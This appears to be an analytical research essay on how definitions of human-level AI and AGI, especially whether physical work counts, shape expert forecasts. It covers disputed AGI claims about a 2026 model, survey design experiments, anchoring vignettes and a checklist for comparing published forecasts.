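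Converting a forecast for the full definition into one for non-physical work is even harder. A median of 2045 for the full definition could mean a 15-year lag after 2030 or a 5-year lag after 2040, and a reader can't tell which from the median alone. A researcher who wants both dates has to ask the same respondents for both, or ask for one date and then how long the lag would be if AI could do non-physical work in 2030 and how long if it could in 2040.

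## Deciding whether a definition has been met

Scoring a forecast of human-level AI requires a way to tell when AI has met the definition. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said that he personally thought "we're there". Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

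Huang had sold OpenAI the chips, and he was replying to the head of the company that built its data center in Texas. The Next Web (2026) adds that OpenAI was less sure by the end of that weekend than at the start. This was also Huang's second such announcement of the year. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, reports that he said in March that AGI "has already been achieved". According to TechSpot, his evidence then was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Astra can't have brought AGI in September if it had already arrived by March, so the two announcements conflict unless Huang meant something different by AGI each time.

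Forecasts can have the same defect. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it. Benaich grades his own predictions every year. He scored the previous ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and he judges a prediction with several conditions by all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so a year from now he could reasonably mark it either way.

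### Astra under the main definitions

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and between 41.4% and 59.3% on three other tests of AI agents. For some of the proposed tests, including Turing's, the only evidence comes from earlier GPT models.

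The table applies the definitions discussed so far, and two others, to Astra. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The table's verdicts are estimates, since nobody has run most of these tests on Astra.

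| Definition | Has Astra met it? | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL | No | Physical work, and gaps in computer work |
| OpenAI's charter | No, if wages measure value | Physical work |
| Coffee test | No evidence that it has | Physical work |
| General AI on Metaculus | No | The robot, and perhaps other tests |
| Weakly general AI on Metaculus | Possibly | Whether one system has passed all four tests |
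| AGI in LEAP | Probably not | Coverage and performance bar |
| AGI in *My AI Opinions* | Probably not | Coverage |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not shown | Performance bar |
| Agüera y Arcas's AGI | Yes, as did earlier models | Generality alone |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Remote jobs pay slightly less than half of US wages, so an AI that can do only those jobs clearly falls short, and by this measure Brockman's claim conflicts with his own company's definition. Counting tasks instead of whole jobs might change that result, because nurses and electricians also do paperwork. Astra would then still have to outperform people at nearly all non-physical work, which nobody has shown.

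Leaving out physical work wouldn't be enough for Astra to meet the definition of HLMI. Astra fails more than a quarter of the tasks on a test of ordinary computer use, so it is unlikely to do every computer task better than people. The comparison is rough, since human workers don't score 100% on such tests either. The same results count against Astra under LEAP's definition, which already leaves out physical work.

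Some verdicts depend on whether a definition can be met by several systems together. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalize and check it. The AGI Society therefore treats the result as evidence of OpenAI's capabilities but not of Astra's. Metaculus's questions require a single system, so the proof wouldn't count for Astra there either. The definition of HLMI refers to "machines", so the work of both models would count if the proof holds up.

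AGI researchers also disagree about Astra for reasons unrelated to robots. Ben Goertzel told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In an April interview he said that AI still lacked abilities such as learning continuously from experience, better memory and more consistent reasoning, all of which an AI could have without being able to make coffee.

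The most direct dispute is over how well a system must perform to count as AGI. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester agrees that Huang gave no definition but objects that several of Marcus's ten tasks describe superintelligence. Forrester and Marcus could accept all of Astra's test scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

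### A poll in which 22% said AGI exists

A month after Astra's release, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports these answers, among others:

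| When AGI will exist | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It already does | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never, because nobody can build it | 3.9% |

The median respondent therefore expects AGI in three to five years, around 2030. LEAP's median expert says 2050, even though both definitions leave out physical work. This gap does not show that researchers have moved their forecasts 20 years earlier since the spring.

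The definitions differ in almost everything except the physical clause. Cybernews asked about "a wide range" of tasks, while LEAP requires success in every non-physical occupation. Cybernews compares the AI with a well-trained person, which is a lower standard than LEAP's 90th percentile of professionals, and sets no limit on cost. An AI could easily meet the Cybernews definition decades before it meets LEAP's.

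The two percentages also measure different things. The 22.3% is the share of people who say that AGI exists, not the probability that it does. It could come from 23 people who are certain and 80 who think the idea is absurd. LEAP's 80% is the probability of a majority vote. Under a majority rule, the Cybernews respondents' answer would be a clear no.

The figure is only a rough measure of opinion. A random sample of this size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 31%, and people who answer a news site's poll aren't a random sample of researchers. Some respondents also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. The percentages imply that 23 people said AGI already exists but only 20 said current methods are enough to build it, so at least three of the 23 must have chosen another answer, such as that current methods might be enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*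 presents the belief that AGI already exists as a sign of continuing disagreement about what the term means. That is probably a better explanation than a sudden change in expectations.

### Fixed tests

By naming a test and a passing score in advance, a forecaster can avoid disputes over whether a definition has been met. Anyone can then check the result, but a machine may pass without having the ability the test's designers wanted to measure. For example, a system that has memorized exam questions can score well without understanding the subject.

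Whether an AI meets a definition can depend on the software used to test it, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. The test puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions in words, and the AI has to work out the goal and the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. If a forecast had set the threshold at 90% without specifying the software, people could have argued for either outcome. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, but the foundation warns that a near-perfect score isn't proof of AGI.

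Fixed tests can also miss an ability that an AI already has, because nobody has run the test. The date for weakly general AI on Metaculus may be late for this reason. Physical tests make the problem worse, because the AI also needs a robot. If Astra took the coffee test and the robot dropped the cup, the judges would have to decide whether the AI or the robot's hand was at fault. A forecast meant to be about AI would then depend partly on what robot was available.

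### Votes by experts

Experts can notice what a fixed test misses, such as that a robot can unlock a door only because it has learned that particular lock. LEAP's AGI question relies on expert judgment, so panelists who answer it are forecasting expert opinion. A panelist who is certain that AI will meet the written definition by 2045 could still give a low probability that a majority will agree, if they expect colleagues to demand more as AI improves. The panel might instead agree too early if people keep using "AGI" more loosely.

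People can disagree widely even about current systems. LEAP's first survey described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the slowest was "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", and one of the survey report's authors replied that some people thought AI had already reached that level in 2025. The critic and those people would probably also vote differently on whether AI had reached AGI, whatever it can do by the end of 2030.

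### Scenarios that combine software and robots

The same three scenarios appear in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency (carrying out tasks independently) and robotics, and describe what AI can do rather than how widely people use it. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. These are some of the examples:

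| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Help in any home or factory |

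LEAP's panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress. The instructions were to pick the best overall match even if some abilities advanced faster than others, but they didn't specify how much weight to give robots.

Imagine that by 2030 AI has reached the rapid level in the four non-physical areas while robots are still at the slow level. There are at least three reasonable ways to choose:

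- Give the five areas equal weight. With slow as 1, moderate as 2 and rapid as 3, the average is 2.6, so the best match is rapid.
- Give physical work half the weight, because it is about half of what people are paid for. The average is 2, so the best match is moderate, although no area is actually at that level.
- Require AI to have every ability in the scenario, as Benaich would. Only the slow scenario qualifies.

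The question is about what the other panelists will choose, so a panelist who expects this future shouldn't simply use their own preferred method. If they expect half the panel to weight the areas equally, 30% to give physical work half the weight and 20% to require every ability, they should answer 50% rapid, 30% moderate and 20% slow. Their answer then depends on how much weight they expect others to give physical work, as well as on how good they expect robots to be.

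A lopsided future like this is quite plausible. Even the slow scenario requires household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, though with occasional human guidance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the critic's forum post, points out in a December 2025 update that the Metaculus forecast for such robots was mid-2032. Robots could therefore fall short of the slow scenario while software goes well beyond it.

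### Best matches, vote shares and probabilities

The critic's first objection, in November 2025, was that panelists had no option for little or no progress. Anyone who expected AI to stagnate had to be counted under "slow", with people who expected it to do half of all day-long freelance software jobs. Calling such a demanding scenario "slow" might also lead panelists to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

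The report's author replied that "best matching" includes outcomes below the slow scenario and above the rapid one, and that adding more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse. This answers the complaint about the missing option, as long as readers know that "slow" includes stagnation, but it doesn't answer the concern about anchoring. The critic suggested asking at least two versions of the question and comparing the results, which is the right way to test for anchoring.

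The original results gave the average expert's view as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. They left out the phrase "best matching", which the author agreed should have been included.

A more serious problem is that these percentages are predicted shares of a vote. The difference is easiest to see by extending the example. Suppose a panelist gives the lopsided future a 40% chance and a future in which all five areas reach the moderate level a 60% chance. In the second future everyone chooses moderate. The share they should expect for each scenario is:

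expected share = Σ P(future) × share of the panel that chooses the scenario in that future

| Scenario | From the lopsided future | From the moderate future | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 0.4 × 50% | 0.6 × 0% | 20% |
| Moderate | 0.4 × 30% | 0.6 × 100% | 72% |
| Slow | 0.4 × 20% | 0.6 × 0% | 8% |

This panelist should answer 20% for rapid progress even though they see no chance of robots reaching the rapid level. The expected share would equal the probability of a best match if the panel were unanimous in every future, but unanimity is less likely the more unevenly AI develops.

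Even with a unanimous panel, some people would misread the question. The example in the forum post is a question about what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, because that is the most likely result of the vote, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%. Others with the same beliefs would give the average result, answering 51% and 49% respectively. LEAP's wording allows both interpretations, so nobody can recover the panelists' probabilities from their answers.

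The report's author at first defended the word "probability". Asking people to predict each other's answers lets the institute reward accuracy, which is hard to do when a question has no objective answer. That is a good reason to ask the question, but not to report the answers as probabilities. By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected its report and its announcement of the survey, which now describe the figures as vote shares. The critic credits another forum member, titotal, with persuading the institute.

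### Economic outcomes

Governments already publish figures on growth and employment, so a forecast that uses them doesn't need a special test or a panel. However, these figures reflect AI's adoption and economic effects as well as its abilities. Share prices respond sooner, but they also depend on what investors already expected. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the market didn't react to Huang's September announcement. Investors may have disbelieved him, or believed him but thought the AGI label wouldn't affect Nvidia's profits.

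Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about the US economy. The median respondent in each group expects annual growth of 2.5%, somewhat above the usual official forecasts. Respondents then made forecasts for each of the three scenarios. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the economists expect 3.5% growth in 2050 and expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55%. The experts attribute only about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

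These changes are large but far below the 15% growth in world output that the 2022 tournament used to define transformative AI. If the economists are right, AI could surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks without growth coming close to that threshold. But Karger and colleagues also cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI. People therefore can't use a growth figure to tell whether AI has reached human level unless they first agree on what human-level AI would do to the economy.

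Karger and colleagues' respondents differ in their long-run forecasts mainly because they disagree about the effects of highly capable AI, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. But some of the disagreement about effects may come from different assumptions about robots. One economist might read the rapid scenario and picture robots in every home, while another pictures brilliant software and clumsy robots and still considers "rapid" the best match. The second would probably forecast fewer lost jobs. In the analysis, this would look like a disagreement about economics, even though the two economists had assumed different robot abilities.

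The Forecasting Research Institute's risk forecasts have the same ambiguity. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. The rapid scenario again includes physical as well as cognitive tasks. But a cyberattack or an engineered virus doesn't require household robots, so a future with rapid software and slow robotics, which neither forecast covers, might have most of the rapid scenario's risk.

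## Writing definitions that make forecasts comparable

Respondents have to guess about anything a definition leaves out, such as whether an AI may use a robot. A survey designer can prevent much of this guessing by filling in a specification with one entry for each part of the definition and writing the question from it. If two surveys give different dates, readers can compare the specifications to see which entries might explain the difference.

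### A specification

The right-hand column gives one possible set of answers.

| Entry | What to decide | Model answer |
|---|---|---|
| List of work | Which occupations and tasks, as of what date? | Everything in the O*NET release in use on January 1, 2026 |
| Physical clause | Do physical tasks count? | Yes in one version, no in the other |
| Robots | Which machines may the AI use? | Any that exist |
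| Performance bar | Which human standard, from what year? | The median person paid to do the task in 2025 |
| Coverage | What share of the work? | 90% of the tasks that count, in every occupation |
| Cost | What is the limit, and does it include robots? | The US cost of human labor in 2025, with robots included |
| Autonomy | May people help? | Not with tasks that count |
| Number of systems | One, or several together? | Several may share the work |
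| Feasibility or adoption | Must the AI exist, be on sale or be in use? | It must exist |
| Conditions | What should respondents assume? | Nothing, so a war could delay the date |
| Resolution | Who decides, and how? | A panel tests the AI on 50 random occupations |

The list of work needs a date because employers keep regrouping tasks into new jobs. The human standard also needs a date because workers use AI too. If an accountant with an AI assistant sets the standard, it rises whenever AI improves, and an AI working alone might never reach it. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem in LEAP's definition of AGI by using professionals' performance in 2025, though it doesn't specify a list of occupations.

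O*NET is convenient because it breaks occupations into tasks, but it covers only paid work in the United States. It also doesn't sort tasks into physical and non-physical ones, so researchers would have to do that themselves and publish the result before anyone makes a forecast.

LEAP's cost limit applies to "inference cost", which is the cost of running the AI model. That limit is enough for desk work, but for physical work the robot may cost far more than the model. A $200,000 robot that lasts four years adds $25 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year, but $100 an hour if it works 500. A definition that includes robots should therefore specify how many hours a year they are assumed to work.

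Testing 50 occupations takes much less work than testing all of them, but it makes the definition slightly easier to meet. An AI that fell short in 5% of occupations would pass less than 10% of the time, and one that fell short in 1% would pass about 60% of the time.

### Two definitions that differ in one clause

Turning the model answers into a definition gives this text, which is the same in both versions:

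> One or more AI systems exist that can do at least 90% of the tasks that count in each occupation, without human help on those tasks. They do each task at least as well as the median person paid to do it in 2025, and at no greater cost than human labor in the United States that year, including the cost of any robots. The systems may use any existing machine and don't have to be on sale or in use. The occupations and tasks are those in the O*NET release in use on January 1, 2026. A task is physical if someone or something has to move, touch or examine a person or object on site to complete it. Using a computer or phone is not physical, and neither is telling someone else how to do a physical task.

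Each version then adds its own physical clause:

- Non-physical version: "Only non-physical tasks count."
- Full version: "Physical and non-physical tasks both count, and the systems must do at least 90% of each."

Because the definition includes the words "of each", any AI that meets the full version also meets the non-physical version, so a consistent forecaster can't give the full version an earlier date. Without those words, an AI could meet the full version and fail the non-physical one. Suppose an occupation has 60 non-physical tasks and 40 physical ones, and an AI can do 50 of the non-physical tasks and all of the physical ones. It can do 90% of the tasks overall, but only 83% of the non-physical ones.

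The surgeon and the chemist who directs technicians by video were hard to classify under earlier definitions. The table shows whether an AI can do enough of each occupation under these two definitions.

| What the AI can do | Non-physical version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Read scans, plan operations and write a surgeon's notes | Enough | Not enough |
| Also operate, using today's surgical robots | Enough | Only if it can do 90% of a surgeon's physical tasks that way |
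| Design a chemist's experiments and direct technicians by video | Enough | Not enough |
| Also do the bench work with laboratory robots | Enough | Enough, if the robots are cheap and good enough |

Surgery counts as physical work even if the surgeon sits at a console, because the instruments touch the patient. In the non-physical version, technicians may do the bench work for the AI, because that work doesn't count. In the full version it does count, so the AI must do it alone. Matching a chemist who never enters the laboratory isn't enough, because O*NET's tasks for chemists include preparing test solutions as well as directing staff.

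Researchers can change any of the shared entries, as long as they make the same change in both versions. In a study of elite professionals, for example, they could set the bar at the 90th percentile in both.

### Giving each version to different people

The most reliable way to measure how the clause about physical work affects forecasts is to randomly give each respondent a definition with or without it. This shows the average effect across a group, but not how much the clause would change any one person's forecast, or why.

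The main cost is the number of people it takes. Answers about human-level AI differ by large multiples, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about this many respondents:

*n* = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, and δ is how much the clause changes their average. In Adamczewski's tables of the 2023 ESPAI answers, the middle 70% of respondents who named years expected the chance of HLMI to reach 50% 7 to 50 years from then. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, that range implies a σ of about 0.95.

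| Effect on a 20-year wait | Respondents per version | Payments at $50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years longer | 280 | $28,000 |
| 2 years longer | 1,560 | $156,000 |

AI Impacts pays its respondents $50 each, or around $100,000 for about 2,000 people. An experiment to detect a two-year effect would need a survey about one and a half times that size. Testing for an effect of five years or more would be affordable as part of a larger survey.

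### Giving both versions to the same person

If each respondent forecasts both versions, their two answers can be compared directly. Someone who expects slow progress will probably give two late dates, but the gap between them still shows what the clause changed. If the logarithms of people's two answers have a correlation of 0.8, about 57 people are enough to detect the five-year effect, instead of the 560 needed when each person forecasts only one version. Asking for both forecasts also shows how many people contradict themselves by giving the full version an earlier date.

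But respondents who see both versions can tell what the researchers are interested in. Some will add a few years to the second date because they think it ought to be different, and a larger sample won't remove that error. The 2018 survey of conference attendees had this problem when it asked about rising shares of tasks.

Randomizing the order is a partial remedy. Half of the respondents see the non-physical version first, and the other half see the full version first. The first answers alone form a randomized experiment, because nobody has seen the other version yet. If the gap between first answers is three years but the average gap within each person is eight, the contrast between the questions has probably exaggerated the effect. Randomizing the order adds no expense, but checking reliably for this exaggeration takes as many people as the first design.

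### Repeating old questions

Repeating a question word for word shows how opinion changes while the definition stays the same. Repetition alone doesn't measure the effect of wording, but without it, a researcher who introduces a new definition can't tell whether the new wording or recent news changed the forecast date.

Repeating a forecasting question works best with the same people. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a LEAP question from the previous summer about how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on Nate Silver's scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. A comparison of two different samples could easily have missed changes this small.

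Surveying the same people again is hard, though. Three years after the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents. They received 84 replies and could match only 49 of them to usable earlier answers.

Adamczewski points out that when ESPAI asks about a fixed number of years from the survey date, the same wording refers to a different calendar year in each round. "In 20 years" meant 2036 in the first round and 2044 in the fourth. Researchers who want to know how the probability for 2040 has changed should ask about 2040 in every round.

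### Interviews about the question

Interviews in which people think aloud while taking the survey, like those of AI Impacts, can show what a respondent pictures when reading "every task", which none of these designs does. Using them to test the two model definitions could reveal that people overlook the cost of robots or treat a surgeon at a console as doing computer work. Interviewers should ask about electricians only after someone has given a date, because the question brings physical work to mind.

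Twenty interviews might take a researcher a few weeks. They can reveal unexpected misreadings, but twenty people are too few to estimate how common a misreading is or how many years it adds to a forecast.

Written comments are an easier way to learn how respondents interpreted a question. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire had an optional box for this after the HLMI question. Any comments that mention robots or manual work would be direct evidence about the gap between tasks and occupations. People who left the box empty could have read the question either way, so the comments can't reliably show how many respondents held each interpretation.

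### Anchoring vignettes

Political scientists faced a similar problem when they asked people in different countries how much say they had in government. Two people with the same amount of say may answer "some" and "a lot". *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed a solution called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves and then rate the people in several short descriptions. One lacks clean water and is helping to elect a candidate who promises to fix this. Another also lacks clean water but can't vote and suffers in silence. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in the ratings show differences in how people use the scale.

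King and colleagues tried this with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. The Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. Comparing each person's self-rating with their ratings of the vignettes reversed the result. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say in government below that of the vignette character who suffers in silence.

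The vignettes for a survey on human-level AI could describe systems instead of people:

- System A does all desk work as well as a typical professional, but can't control a robot.
- System B also operates existing trucks, surgical robots and laboratory robots as well as people do.
- System C also wires houses and cares for hospital patients, at a lower cost than human workers.

Respondents would first say when they expect a 50% chance of HLMI, then do the same for each system in random order. Two people might answer like this:

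| | First respondent | Second respondent |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 2043 | 2030 |
| System B | 2050 | 2036 |
| System C | 2060 | 2044 |
| HLMI | 2045 | 2045 |

Both respondents expect HLMI in 2045, so an ordinary survey would record agreement. But the first expects HLMI 15 years before a machine that can wire houses, so they must be leaving electricians' work out of HLMI, while the second may be including it. Their dates for desk work also differ by 13 years, which their HLMI dates don't show.

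With three vignettes, King and colleagues would recode each answer on a scale from 1 (below all the vignettes) to 7 (above all of them). The first respondent's HLMI date falls between systems A and B, so it becomes a 3, while the second's becomes a 7. If most HLMI forecasts scored 3 and most FAOL forecasts scored 7, that would strongly support the idea that only the question about occupations makes people include physical work.

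This use of vignettes goes beyond the original method. King and colleagues correct for differences in how people use the answer scale, and assume that everyone understands the question in the same way. With HLMI, we need to test that assumption. The vignettes can therefore show which systems the first respondent's 2045 could cover, but they can't turn it into a corrected date. They also can't distinguish someone who deliberately left out physical work from someone who forgot about it.

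Two assumptions carry over. The first is that everyone pictures system C in roughly the same way, which is easier than agreeing on what "every task" means but not guaranteed. The second is that each person forecasts HLMI and the systems in the same way. Someone who guesses at HLMI but thinks hard about the vignettes would violate the second assumption.

This method adds three questions per person. King and colleagues offer a statistical model that needs vignette answers from only part of the sample, and a later paper, *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, develops ways to choose better vignettes and save money. The comparison in the table still requires all four dates from the same person.

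### Improving a definition without losing the time series

A long-running survey becomes more valuable with each round, so its organizers are reluctant to change the wording. AI Impacts has kept nearly all of its questions identical since 2016, apart from additions and small edits that keep task descriptions accurate. This consistency allows it to show that the forecast date for HLMI has moved 19 years earlier, but it also means that after four rounds nobody knows whether respondents take HLMI to include physical work.

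The remedy is to run both wordings in the same round and assign them at random. With invented numbers, the expected waits might look like this:

| Round | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 years | Not asked |
| Second | 24 years | 30 years |
| Third | 20 years (estimated) | 25 years |

Because the second round used both wordings, the researchers could see that the wait fell from 30 years to 24 under the old one. If they had used only the new wording in that round, the wait would have stayed at 30 years, and readers would have thought that opinion hadn't changed. The new wording makes the wait 1.25 times as long, so dividing the third round's 25 years by 1.25 continues the old series at 20.

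One overlapping round may not be enough, because that ratio can change. In 2016, the wait for FAOL was about 2.7 times the wait for HLMI. If AI Impacts had dropped the HLMI question after that round and kept only FAOL, dividing the 2024 FAOL wait of 74 years by 2.7 would have put HLMI in 2051. People who answered the HLMI question in 2024 gave 2042, so the estimate would have been nine years too late.

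Keeping the old wording for a small part of the sample is safer. A tenth of the 2024 respondents would be about 160 people. If they all named years and their answers varied as much as in 2023, the survey could estimate the date under the old wording to within two or three years.

### Do respondents read long definitions?

There is evidence that some forecasters overlook the limits of the measure they are forecasting. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which people predicted AI's progress over the coming year, including its score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Epoch AI calculated from the survey's background notes that the score couldn't exceed 1.82, but some people forecast higher scores. AI Digest gives the maximum as around 2.0, which might explain a few of these forecasts, but Epoch AI suspects from the reasons people wrote down that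 they hadn't considered the limit.

People seem to have followed the definition better in another question from the same survey, which asked for AI companies' annualized revenue. This is easy to confuse with revenue for the full year. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly used annualized revenue, two clearly used full-year revenue, and 22 didn't say enough to tell. "Annualized" was part of what people had to forecast, while the limit on RE-Bench scores was in a "more info" section.

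This suggests putting the clause about physical work in the question itself, as a short sentence, and leaving the resolution rules in the longer text. Researchers can then check whether respondents noticed the clause by asking, after the forecast, whether an AI that couldn't wire a house would qualify. The check is especially useful if the versions with and without the clause get the same forecast date, because it can help show whether respondents ignored the clause or expect robots to catch up as soon as AI can do all desk work.

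Researchers should publish the results with and without the respondents who fail the check, because careful readers may have different views about AI from everyone else.

### Will people still picture different systems?

Better wording won't make survey answers fully comparable. King and colleagues note that after half a century of work on clearer questions, many important surveys were still not fully comparable. They also warn that very concrete questions can produce more consistent answers without measuring the intended concept any better. For instance, a question about folding a particular shirt is clear, but it measures little of what housework involves.

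A precise phrase can also refer to different things for different people. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US workers and Anthropic staff how much of their own current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of Anthropic staff said at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers. For some US workers, their own work is nursing or driving, while most people at an AI company presumably work at a computer. Physical work may therefore explain part of this gap, even though it does not appear in the question.

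Physical work probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement between US adults and Anthropic's staff. Sacher and colleagues found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which is the same event for everyone. To measure the effect of physical work, they could compare US workers in desk jobs with those in manual jobs, or ask everyone about the same list of occupations.

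Differences in what respondents imagine matter less when researchers compare two versions of a question than when they report a single date. If people vary in how capable they imagine a robot electrician to be, random assignment spreads that variation evenly across both versions. The variation makes the estimated effect less precise but doesn't bias it. A misreading that only one version encourages is more serious because it can bias the estimate. Interviews and vignettes can find such misreadings.

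### A checklist for published forecasts

Most readers can't run an experiment and have to compare whatever dates are available. 80,000 Hours sets a good example by noting the definition beside each group's forecast, and it marks the definition used by AI company leaders as unclear. But it gives every group some weight in its overall judgment, so it combines dates for different events.

The checklist below compares two surveys that were both open in December 2024. The median date for HLMI was 2030 in the AI Digest survey and 2042 in the 2024 round of ESPAI.

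| What to check | AI Digest survey | ESPAI 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What wording did respondents see? | Two published descriptions disagree | HLMI, as in earlier rounds |
| Does physical work count? | Unclear | Yes, as part of "every task", but the wording doesn't mention it |
| What are the performance bar and cost limit? | Better than humans, and in one description also cheaper | Better and cheaper than human workers |
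| When did people answer? | Before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 | December 2024 |
| Who answered? | 421 people, mostly recruited through X and a newsletter | 1,580 people who published at six AI venues in 2023 |
| Did they name years or probabilities? | Apparently years | Half named each |
| What does the date summarize? | The middle of the individual median years | The point where the averaged curve reaches 50% |
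| Does it assume that HLMI will arrive? | Not stated | No |

The biggest problem is unclear wording. Epoch AI quotes the ESPAI definition of HLMI as covering "every task" and adds that this seemingly includes robotics. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the respondents forecast AI that is better than humans at "every cognitive task". Both organizations worked on Epoch AI's post about the survey, so even people close to the survey describe the question differently. Epoch AI's version is more likely to be right because it quotes the wording, but only the original questionnaire can confirm it.

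Some of the 12-year gap comes from the way ESPAI asks its questions. In 2023, respondents asked to name years expected to wait 17 years for HLMI, while respondents as a whole expected to wait 24. If the same ratio held in 2024, those asked to name years would have put HLMI in about 2037. The different ways of combining answers probably explain little of the remaining seven years, since they barely change ESPAI's median date.

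Timing may have made a small difference. About two thirds of the people on the AI Digest leaderboard made their predictions after the o3 announcement, and AI Digest reports that those forecasts were generally more optimistic about progress. Who responded probably mattered more, because people who follow an AI newsletter and volunteer forecasts are likely to expect faster progress than a broad group of researchers. Of these respondents, 90% expected HLMI by 2040.

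If Epoch AI quoted the question correctly, both groups forecast HLMI under the same definition, so the clause about physical work can't explain any of the 12-year difference between 2030 and 2042. Someone who had read only the AI Futures Project's description might conclude instead that physical work adds those 12 years.
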